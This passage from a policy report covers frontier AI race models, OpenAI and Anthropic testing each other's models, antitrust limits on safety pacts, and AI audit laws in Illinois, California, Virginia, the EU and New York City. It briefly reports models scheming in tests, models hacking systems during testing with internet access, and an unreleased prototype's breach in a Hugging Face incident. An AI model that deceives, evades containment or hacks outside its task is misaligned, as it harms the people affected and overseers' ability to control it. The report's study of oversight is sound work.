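| Two teams, *e* = 1, *µ* = 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1, *µ* = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Reducing enmity between teams always lowers the risk, as does a technology that rewards skill more than corner-cutting. Adding teams usually raises the risk, but can lower it when teams know only their own capabilities and skill matters a lot, because a weak, reckless team is less likely to win in a larger field.

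Cooperation tends to reduce enmity and reveal capabilities at the same time, so its overall effect depends on which change is larger. In the two-team race with *µ* = 2, the risk is 33% if enmity is at its maximum and each team knows only its own capability. If cooperation then makes both capabilities public, the risk falls only if enmity also drops below about 0.76. Once enmity is below about 0.29, making capabilities public lowers the risk even if enmity drops no further. Openness may therefore reduce risk among companies that already get on fairly well but increase it among bitter rivals.

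### How far the result applies

The risk in the model comes from developers knowing about each other's capabilities, not their safety methods. When the Frontier Model Forum's members exchange jailbreaks, they learn how to protect their products but little about who is ahead. OpenAI and Anthropic's recent publication of their training-loss figures is closer to the risk in the model, because a rival could use such figures to estimate how close the race is.

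The race looks especially dangerous under the assumptions that the first team to finish wins everything, that precautions always slow a team down, and that teams make their choices once and cannot strike a deal. Real developers release new models every few months and may lose customers after an accident. Armstrong and colleagues recognise that teams could agree to take more precautions than they would in equilibrium, but they do not model how such an agreement would work.

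Later models change some of these assumptions. *To regulate or not* (2019) assumes that the risk falls on the developer that ignores safety, while a disaster in Armstrong and colleagues' model hurts everyone. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) lets competitors share the market in proportion to their speed, so a slower company still earns something.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a newer model, by Fudenberg and Koh, that reaches a different conclusion about secrecy. In it, two companies share the risk of a disaster and choose how fast to advance. They race forever if the risk is low but not if it is high. Hidden capabilities make it harder for them to sustain a slower pace.

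The two results are probably compatible. The teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model have no agreement to slow down, so knowing that a rival is close only gives the leader a reason to cut corners. If two companies do have such an agreement, each needs to know that the other isn't secretly moving ahead. This suggests that developers should agree on some restraint before they reveal much about their capabilities, or at least at the same time.

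People may also react to a race differently from the teams in a model. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of players raced for at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of the game ending after each further round. As the title indicates, players made unsafe choices when they fell behind. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, by contrast, the leader has to cut corners to stay in front when capabilities are public. A ranking of capabilities could create either kind of pressure, though players in a game have much less at stake than a company does.

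Cotra notes that OpenAI and Anthropic each reported slowing their reinforcement learning to improve safety after last summer's incidents, so competition did not prevent all restraint. But in November, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as in the past. The companies' public talk of cooperation has not yet produced an obvious slowdown.

### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

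The clearest example of rivals examining each other's products is from the summer of 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on the other's released models. They published the results that August. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 and compared them with four of its own models, including o3 and GPT-4o. Both companies relaxed some external safeguards on their models so that filters wouldn't interfere with the tests.

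The main results of OpenAI's tests were as follows:

- **Conflicting instructions.** The Claude models were slightly better than o3 at obeying a developer's standing instructions when a user tried to override them.
- **Jailbreaks.** The Claude models did worse overall than OpenAI's reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini. In one scenario they were about level with o3 once OpenAI allowed for mistakes by the automated grader.
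- **False statements.** The Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in these tests. OpenAI's reasoning models refused less often but made up more answers.
- **Scheming.** o3 and Sonnet 4 had the lowest rates of deceptive behaviour. Opus 4 did worse with its step-by-step reasoning switched on than with it off.

Anthropic's tests in turn found weaknesses in OpenAI's models. VentureBeat reported that general chat models such as GPT-4.1 were easier to misuse than the reasoning models.

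The exercise provides some support for the idea that companies can use flaws found in one another's models to find flaws in their own. In one test, OpenAI replayed conversations that its human testers had used to make OpenAI's models break their instructions. The Claude models resisted most of these attacks but gave way in some conversations where the user kept pushing. This comparison favored Claude, because the testers had designed the attacks for OpenAI's models.

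Changes caused by the exercise are much harder to find. OpenAI says GPT-5 improved on flattery, false statements and resistance to misuse, all of which Anthropic had examined. But OpenAI launched GPT-5 before publishing the results, and says Anthropic's findings generally matched problems it was already working on. OpenAI recommended paying particular attention to the Claude models' results on false statements, but it is unclear what Anthropic changed in response. The main benefits may have been a second opinion and some new tests, such as scenarios involving whistleblowing.

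OpenAI and Anthropic tried to reach a more formal agreement to test each other's models in 2026. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* revealed the talks in September. A Chinese summary of the story, 华尔街见闻's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, gives the proposed terms. The agreement would have been legally binding, covered only models already on sale, and required each company not to keep the other's data.

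Ehsan (2026) writes in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* that the companies abandoned the deal for unknown reasons. He suggests two obstacles. A tester could use a rival's answers to train a cheaper imitation of its model, a practice called distillation. A company that received a warning and released its model anyway would also have created evidence for a future lawsuit.

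The promise not to keep data would have reduced the danger of distillation, and ordinary customers can already send prompts to a released model. The legal worry, which embedded assessments also raise, seems more serious.

Even the completed deal would not have covered the unreleased prototype behind the Hugging Face incident. The two companies also had similar accidents during testing that summer. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that an OpenAI incident involving the testing company Irregular closely resembled one that Anthropic had disclosed a week earlier. The tests gave models internet access, and the companies involved had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards. A shared checklist might have prevented the second accident if somebody had already understood the first, but the order of disclosure does not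 show whether anyone had.

### What shared benchmarks did for capability

Shared tests of capability have a longer history than shared tests of safety. ImageNet gave researchers more than a million labelled photographs and, from 2010, a yearly contest to classify them. Programs had five guesses per photograph, and the 2010 winner got about 28% wrong. In 2012 a neural network now known as AlexNet got about 15% wrong, while the runner-up got about 26% wrong. Because both were tested on the same photographs, researchers could compare them directly, and most of the field soon switched to neural networks. By 2017 the winner's error rate was just over 2%.

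The ImageNet contest probably shortened the argument over which method was better, but it wasn't the only cause of the progress. ImageNet was also a source of training data, and graphics chips were becoming fast enough to train larger networks.

MLCommons' older benchmark, MLPerf, measures speed. In 2023 MLCommons reported that the best training results had become up to 49 times faster in five years. Doubling every two years would have made them less than six times faster (2^2.5 ≈ 5.7). But companies entered much larger machines in later rounds, and they would have wanted faster training even without a benchmark. Still, the public results let engineers see which designs worked, and chip makers could advertise their scores.

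Both histories suggest that a shared test can speed up work on whatever it measures, which is useful when the test measures safeguards. But TruthfulQA scores rise closely with general ability, so competition to top a benchmark like it may mostly speed up capability work.

### Whether audits affect sales and release dates

Little direct evidence shows that AI audits attract cautious customers. Ehsan expects banks, hospitals and governments to pay for externally validated models once a regulator requires them. He also reports that Microsoft's Copilot assistant for office work has passed 30 million paid seats, mostly with such buyers. If so, the lack of a standard audit has not kept these customers away, although some might have bought Copilot sooner or used it for more sensitive work if they had trusted it more.

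An audit could bring AI to some customers sooner and to others later. If it delayed a launch by one month but cut a hospital's own checks from six months to two, the hospital could start using the model three months earlier, while a customer who runs no checks would get it a month later. Developers could help show how common each outcome is by publishing each model's planned and actual release dates and whether an audit caused any delay.

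Outside testing does not have to delay a launch, because the developer can do other work in the meantime. A delay becomes likely when the testers find a problem that takes a long time to fix. There is still no good public example of a frontier developer postponing a major launch for that reason.

### Competition law

An agreement to slow down would most reduce the pressure to rush, but it carries the most legal risk. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act prohibits agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain trade. Two developers that exchange a list of jailbreaks can still compete on price, quality and release dates, but if they agree to delay more capable models, their customers may get worse products than they would under competition.

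Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that four consumers filed a class action on 18 September against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the maker of Grok. The plaintiffs allege that the companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products, and they want an injunction and triple damages.

The plaintiffs rely on public statements and press reports, and do not allege that the safety concerns are fake. They say Amodei's essay was the offer and the other executives' replies were the acceptance. They also cite Amodei's remark that some safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk. Using the remark this way could discourage other executives from raising the antitrust question openly. The plaintiffs do not object to companies asking the government for rules, according to Fortune's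 *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said that the company's safety work with Anthropic and Google didn't need a waiver, and compared that work with cooperation between airlines. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) also describes a bill from Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff that would create a narrow exemption, letting companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract their data. The exemption would protect much of what the Frontier Model Forum does, but apparently not an agreement to delay a model.

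Lawyers disagree about how much protection from antitrust law companies need. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. He is probably right about sharing test methods and information about flaws. But an agreement on the pace of development could still be illegal, even if companies made it for safety reasons. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety.

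Government guidance is also old. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) notes that the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) last issued guidelines on collaboration between competitors in 2000 and are now updating them. Clear examples in the new guidelines would help smaller developers most, because they can afford fewer lawyers to interpret vague rules.

Officials have shown little sympathy for a broad antitrust exemption. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for both regulation and an antitrust shield (Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). The Trump administration dismissed the companies' request as "moat-digging", an attempt to keep competitors out (Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Outside the government, Hanley and Rao (2026) partly agree. In *How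 to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, they call the request a ruse and propose a structure for safety talks until the government takes the lead.

It is reasonable to be suspicious of a safety agreement between leading AI companies, because a cartel could also slow their product releases. An agreement would be easier to trust if it named a specific danger, ended when the companies had dealt with that danger, and left them free to compete on everything else.

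### Safety knowledge that helps rivals build

Changing the law would not remove the other main obstacle, which is that methods for making AI safer often make it more useful too. Safety researchers did much to develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers train the model to produce the kind that people prefer. The method also helped turn models that only continued a piece of text into products such as ChatGPT. A company that shared it early would have helped its rivals both control their models and sell them.

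The 2025 exercise produced a similar lesson. OpenAI concluded that models that reason step by step were generally among the strongest in the safety tests, and noted that reasoning also improves capabilities. A competitor that wanted a safer model would therefore have had another reason to build a more powerful one. But Opus 4's results on scheming show that reasoning doesn't improve every kind of safety.

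Developers protect commercially sensitive information even when they invite outsiders to check their work. In a pilot risk report, Anthropic (2025) removed such information from the public version where it thought the public benefit did not justify disclosure, but let METR read the unredacted report. Anthropic gave a related reason for its larger redactions in November 2026.

The amount of spillover depends on what a company shares. An accident report does little to help a rival build a better model, while a training method may directly improve the rival's next model.

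Cooperation can bring AI sooner and still make its arrival safer, but only if it saves more time on safety work than on capability work. If developers are 18 months from building a dangerous ability and 24 months from knowing how to control it, they will be able to build it six months before they can control it. Cooperation that saves six months of safety work and two months of capability work shortens that dangerous period to two months (18 − 16). If it instead saves two months of safety work and six of capability work, the period grows to ten months (22 − 12).

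## Do audits have to be required by law?

Cooperation between developers covers only the companies that agree to it, while a law can also cover those that refuse. To write one, legislators have to decide which companies need an audit, who may carry it out, and what happens after a bad result. Illinois is the first US state to require frontier developers to hire an independent auditor, but its audits don't begin until 2028, and national policy still relies on a voluntary agreement.

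### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (his new name for AI) with executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

1. The company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and use, and tries to stop them from hacking other systems.
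2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that staff fix the problems it reveals.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal teams and the external auditor, and makes sure that staff fix the problems.

The board committee is a useful addition because it puts an outsider's findings in front of people who can overrule the managers. But the four layers don't require the auditor's report to be published and set no penalty for ignoring it, and the companies took on no new legal obligations. Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump called the accord "morally binding". Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump's AI adviser David Sacks praised the companies for "accepting responsibility".

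The signatories acknowledged that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that Trump was also considering a ten-person board to police AI safety. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that month, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies hadn't done enough to prevent serious harm.

The accord seems to have had some effect, since the same six companies agreed in December to hire their auditors by the end of the month. Any of them could still withdraw, and Amazon and Microsoft have not signed.

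### What Illinois requires

The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, requires a yearly independent audit. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) notes that California and New York already had safety and reporting rules for large developers, but neither requires such an audit. The Illinois law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the audit requirement a year later, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

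The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a developer to get an audit if it has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and, with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The revenue threshold spares small companies, but it could also exempt a well-funded laboratory that sells very little. Safe Superintelligence, for example, might be exempt, and it has few customers who could demand an audit instead.

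The auditor checks whether the developer has written, published and followed a safety framework for catastrophic risks, and has met the Act's other transparency rules. A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. The framework must cover the developer's internal use of its models as well as public releases, but it doesn't have to cover bias, emotional dependence or sexual images.

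The Act gives auditors much stronger access rights than most voluntary evaluators have. A developer must show them everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of its public documents. It can make them read the material on its premises and restrict what they copy, but it can't refuse to show it.

The rules on independence are weaker. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, though the fee can't depend on the result and neither party may have a financial interest in the other. Under a similar arrangement, auditors in Gujarat gave factories false reports. Random assignment, central payment and re-checks made those auditors more honest, but Illinois has adopted none of these measures. The Act also doesn't define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether Accenture could audit Anthropic while the two companies have a large commercial partnership.

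Illinois tells auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", which don't yet exist for frontier AI. Each developer also sets the thresholds in its own framework, so a company with a weak framework could still pass an audit.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It can remove trade secrets and material that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must explain the redactions as far as those concerns allow. State officials are also entitled only to a redacted version, although another clause anticipates that they may hold an unredacted one. This could be a serious gap, because regulators might not see the evidence they need to judge whether the auditor was too lenient.

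An unfavourable report does not stop a release. The auditor must describe any material failures to comply and recommend improvements, but the company doesn't have to adopt the recommendations or even reply. The Belfer Center study found few public responses, so a duty to respond would have been a valuable addition that imposed little burden.

The state attorney general can sue a developer that skips the audit or breaks its own framework. The penalty is at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A first fine can't exceed 0.2% of annual revenue, even for the smallest company the Act covers. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a moderate-assurance audit costs $1 million or more, so a company could pay less for skipping the audit than for getting one. The fine therefore adds little pressure, though most companies would probably comply anyway to avoid a public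 lawsuit.

The Act also requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. This seems to address a complaint in Freedman and Hadfield's *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* (2026). They point out that the public knows about last summer's hacking incidents only because the companies chose to disclose them, and that Anthropic found its own cases months late, after OpenAI's announcement led it to review its records.

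Yet Illinois law might not have required either company to disclose anything. Three of the four kinds of critical incident involve death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth involves a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke such deception, in a way that shows materially higher catastrophic risk. It is doubtful whether the Hugging Face breach would have qualified. A good auditor might have noticed the weak containment beforehand, but only if the company's framework included a standard to check it against.

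### California regulates the auditors and Virginia studies them

California has begun to regulate AI auditors without making developers use them. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have required third-party audits. On 9 September 2026 he signed two narrower bills, SB 813 and AB 1405.

SB 813 sets up a system for recognising independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that assess AI developers, but explicitly leaves developers free to operate without an audit (final text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, 2026). The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* calls the scheme "voluntary". By 1 January 2028, a state agency must publish criteria for IVOs, covering their expertise, conflicts of interest and independence from the companies they assess. The agency must also decide when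 to suspend or remove them. IVOs may charge developers market rates but can't accept a fee that depends on the result.

Each IVO will have to send the legislature a yearly report on its methods, governance and funding. The report doesn't have to include what the IVO found at the companies it examined, so Californians may learn very little about the models from it.

An early draft of the bill gave developers a strong reason to volunteer for audits, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). If a certified model injured someone, a court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise. Legislators dropped this presumption, and under the final law an audit can be evidence in court but can't settle the case. The presumption would also have given developers a strong incentive to look for the most lenient certifier.

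AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From then on, only registered auditors may offer, sell or carry out a "covered" audit. SB 813 uses that term for an audit of the controls a company needs to comply with state law, so the restriction probably wouldn't cover many voluntary tests. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) shows that legislators also softened the rules on auditors taking jobs at companies they audit. A 2025 draft would have stopped an auditor from joining the audited company for 12 months after the audit. The final version bars auditors from seeking or accepting a job there while they are working on the audit.

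A register lets the state punish bad auditors by removing them from the market. But Gujarat could also withdraw an auditor's certification, and this power did little while nobody re-checked the readings. California will let the public report misconduct, though few people will see enough of an audit to recognise it.

As introduced, Virginia's HB 797 would have let IVOs apply to a state agency for a licence, according to VPAP's *HB797* (2026). The version approved on 8 April, according to FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence; framework for person/entity acting as an independent verification org* (2026), only orders a study. The Virginia General Assembly's *2026 Uncodified Acts* (2026) directs a legislative commission to evaluate whether a framework for IVOs is feasible and what effect it would have.

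Under the parallel *Chapter 426*, the commission has to study licensing only if it first recommends a framework, and it must report by 1 November 2026. In *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, the Transparency Coalition expects a licensing bill in early 2027 if the law works as intended. The coalition campaigns for such laws, and the act does not commit Virginia to one.

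### The European code

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce "systemic" risks. A company can show that it meets these duties by signing and following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. A company that doesn't sign must still comply with the Act and show this in another way.

The code, as quoted by Charnock and colleagues, requires signatories to have "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test their models. There are two main exceptions. A developer can skip outside evaluation if its model is similar to, or safer than, one already shown to be safe enough, or if it searched early for qualified evaluators and found none. The second exception is a practical response to a shortage of evaluators, but it also gives companies an incentive to search half-heartedly.

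The code requires tests of models, while Illinois requires a check on whether the company followed its own framework. A developer that operates in both places may eventually need both. A model test could reveal a danger that the framework overlooked, and a compliance audit could show that staff ignored the framework even though the model did well in tests.

European regulators have stronger remedies than Illinois does. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking the AI Act's rules on these models. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, the maximum is $300 million, 300 times the maximum first fine in Illinois. The Commission can also order a provider to withdraw a model from the European market.

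| Measure | Who must have an outside check? | Who may do it? | Against what standard? | What does the public see? | What follows a bad result? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| White House accord | Six companies, by promise | An independent auditor or evaluator | The company's own controls | No promise to publish | The board should make sure staff fix the problem |
| Illinois | Developers above the computing and revenue limits, from 2028 | A qualified third party with no financial interest | The Act and the company's own framework | A summary and a redacted report | A possible fine, but no automatic halt |
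| California | Nobody | Registered auditors, from 2029, for covered audits | State criteria for IVOs, due by 2028 | Information about the auditors | No new penalty for the developer |
| Virginia | Nobody | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided |
| EU code | Signatories with models that pose systemic risk | Qualified independent evaluators | The code's rules on model evaluation | Summaries where they help to manage the risk | Possible fines or withdrawal under the AI Act |

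### Proposals in Congress

A federal law could replace this patchwork. Freedman and Hadfield support the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill under which licensed IVOs would judge whether a company's safety framework keeps catastrophic risks within acceptable bounds. This is harder than checking whether the company followed its framework, but more useful, because the IVOs could find that the framework itself is too weak.

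It also gives the IVO a lot of power, because the IVO decides how much risk is acceptable. Licensing would at least let the government remove an evaluator that approved everything. Freedman runs Fathom, the organisation that sponsored SB 813, according to ISE Magazine's *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework*. He is therefore promoting an oversight model that his organisation has spent years developing.

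Anthropic has circulated a different bill, which Politico published on 16 October 2026. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web, October 2026) reports that safety advocates considered the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Under the draft, evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

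Removing the licence would let experienced nonprofits start work sooner, but would also make it easier for a developer to choose a friendly evaluator. The word "imminent" could matter even more, because a model might make it much easier to develop a biological weapon over the next two years, yet the government might have no evidence that anybody was about to use one.

The draft would also override some state laws and, depending on the wording, could cancel the Illinois audits before the first one takes place. Anthropic replied that this part was "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite the provision. That answers the objection to the override, but not the objections to unlicensed evaluators or the high threshold for blocking a model.

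### What happened when New York City required audits

New York City's Local Law 144 offers some evidence about what a mandate achieves. The law, which the city has enforced since July 2023, applies to employers that use certain automated tools to choose whom to hire or promote. They must have had the tools audited for bias by an independent auditor within the past year, and must post a summary of the results online.

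The auditor compares how often the software selects people of different sexes and races:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group ÷ selection rate of the most-selected group

If the software selects 30 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men, the ratio for women is 0.6 (30% ÷ 50%). The city sets no minimum, so an employer could publish a very low ratio and keep using the software without breaking Local Law 144. The published figure might still help an applicant sue under other discrimination laws.

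For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and co-authors had student investigators look for the required documents at 391 employers. The students found 18 audits, posted by fewer than 5% of the employers, and 13 of the notices that are supposed to tell applicants about the software.

Most of the others may not have broken the law. If only 5% of these employers used a tool that the law covers, about 20 needed an audit and nearly all of them had posted one. If half did, fewer than one in ten of those that needed an audit had posted one. Outsiders can't tell which is closer to the truth, because employers decide for themselves whether the law applies and don't have to disclose their decision.

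The city's rules make it easy for an employer to decide that it doesn't need an audit. They cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. A company could use software to score every applicant, ask a manager to "consider" the scores alongside an interview, and conclude that the rules don't apply, even if the manager follows the scores almost every time.

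An employer with a bad result also had a reason not to publish it. The fine is at most $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for each later one, although each day of use can count as a separate violation. Publishing an impact ratio of 0.6 could lead to a much more expensive discrimination case. The city relied largely on complaints to find violations, but applicants rarely know what software has rejected them.

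New York's state comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement in December 2025. The responsible department had received two complaints in about two years. It had checked 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies. Some of the low compliance was therefore probably due to actual violations, which better enforcement could have found.

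Illinois has avoided the worst of these design faults. Its computing and revenue thresholds leave less room for interpretation than a test based on how much a manager relies on a score. Starting in 2027, large frontier developers must also file a disclosure statement, and the state will publish a list of those that have. Because there are only a handful of these companies, officials and journalists should quickly notice a missing audit.

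But Illinois, like New York City, hasn't set a pass mark. Its law can ensure that an audit takes place, but not that the audit is demanding.

### The case against a mandate

Opponents of mandates worry that too few people can do the audits. If eight developers each needed ten specialists for six months a year, the audits would require 40 full-time specialists, more than METR's entire staff. Developers could satisfy a premature mandate by hiring firms that know how to write audit reports but not how to test a frontier model.

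Freedman and Hadfield reply that METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio, cybersecurity companies and accounting firms already have much of the expertise, but that no system requires and rewards its use. A guaranteed market would probably attract more people, but it can't produce experienced evaluators immediately, and the developers competing for the same specialists can pay very well. Illinois has allowed about 18 months between signing the law and the first audits, which is a reasonable compromise but may still be too short.

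Legislators could also set a standard before anyone knows what works. A law written in 2024 might sensibly have required a high HELM Safety score, but the leading models now score almost the same on it. Local Law 144 requires a specific calculation, which makes audits easy to compare, but an employer can comply without checking for bias against older or disabled applicants.

Illinois avoids this by referring to general standards and best practices, which can change without a new law. However, auditors and developers will largely decide what those words mean. California's approach is more promising here because its agency must regularly review its criteria and consult safety experts, consumer groups and engineers from competing companies.

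Cost is the weakest of the three objections to the Illinois law, which exempts small developers, but it is stronger against broader laws. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *AB 1405* records a warning from the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, that audits were expensive and the auditing industry was still developing. By August 2025 the group had formally opposed the bill, in a letter on *Assembly Bill 1405* (2025).

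Small auditors might suffer more than other small companies. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) reports an official estimate of $5 million to $10 million a year to run an earlier version of the register. If 20 auditors had to cover the lower figure through fees, each would pay $250,000 a year. A large accounting firm could afford that, but many nonprofits could not, which would worsen the shortage of evaluators. California could prevent this by paying part of the cost or basing fees on an auditor's size.

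A more general argument for waiting is that voluntary embedded assessments began only this year, and legislators could learn from them before writing detailed rules. This is a good reason to keep the rules on method flexible, but a much weaker reason to delay a basic right of access, because a company that dislikes what the evaluators are learning can end a voluntary assessment at any time.

### Whether insurers and customers could replace a law

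Insurers could in principle make developers get audits without legislation. They would charge less to a company with a good audit report, or refuse to cover a company that has no report, much as the nuclear industry's joint insurer rewards well-run plants.

This could work well for ordinary accidents. If a $1 million audit reduces the yearly chance of a $200 million claim from 2% to 1%, expected claims fall by $2 million a year. The insurer could then cut the premium by as much as $2 million, which is more than the developer spent on the audit.

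An insurer's incentive to require audits mostly disappears when the risk is a catastrophe. Suppose an accident would do $100 billion of damage, the developer's policy pays at most $500 million, and a $1 million audit would halve the yearly chance of the accident from 0.1% to 0.05%. The audit would save the public an expected $50 million a year, but it would reduce the insurer's expected claims by only $250,000, which doesn't justify the price. Raising the policy limit would help, but no insurer could credibly promise to pay for the worst outcomes, and a bankrupt developer couldn't pay for them either.

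Freedman and Hadfield argue that insurers currently have no trusted outside basis for evaluating catastrophic AI risks, so independent verification has to come first. If they are right, insurance can't create an audit industry, though it could strengthen an existing one. A law could start the process by requiring audits and giving insurers access to the results.

Large customers, such as banks and government departments, can refuse to buy from a developer that hasn't been audited, without waiting for Congress. This pressure could be very effective for privacy or reliability, which affect the customer directly. But so far businesses have bought AI in huge quantities without a standard audit, and a customer has little reason to pay extra to protect people it has no connection with.

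Customers also have little influence over systems they can't buy. The prototype that mainly drove the Hugging Face incident was never meant for sale, so no purchasing contract would have covered it. A buyer could demand an audit of the whole company, including its internal models, but only a very large buyer could expect a frontier developer to agree. The US government is probably the best candidate, but its current policy is to let the companies regulate themselves.
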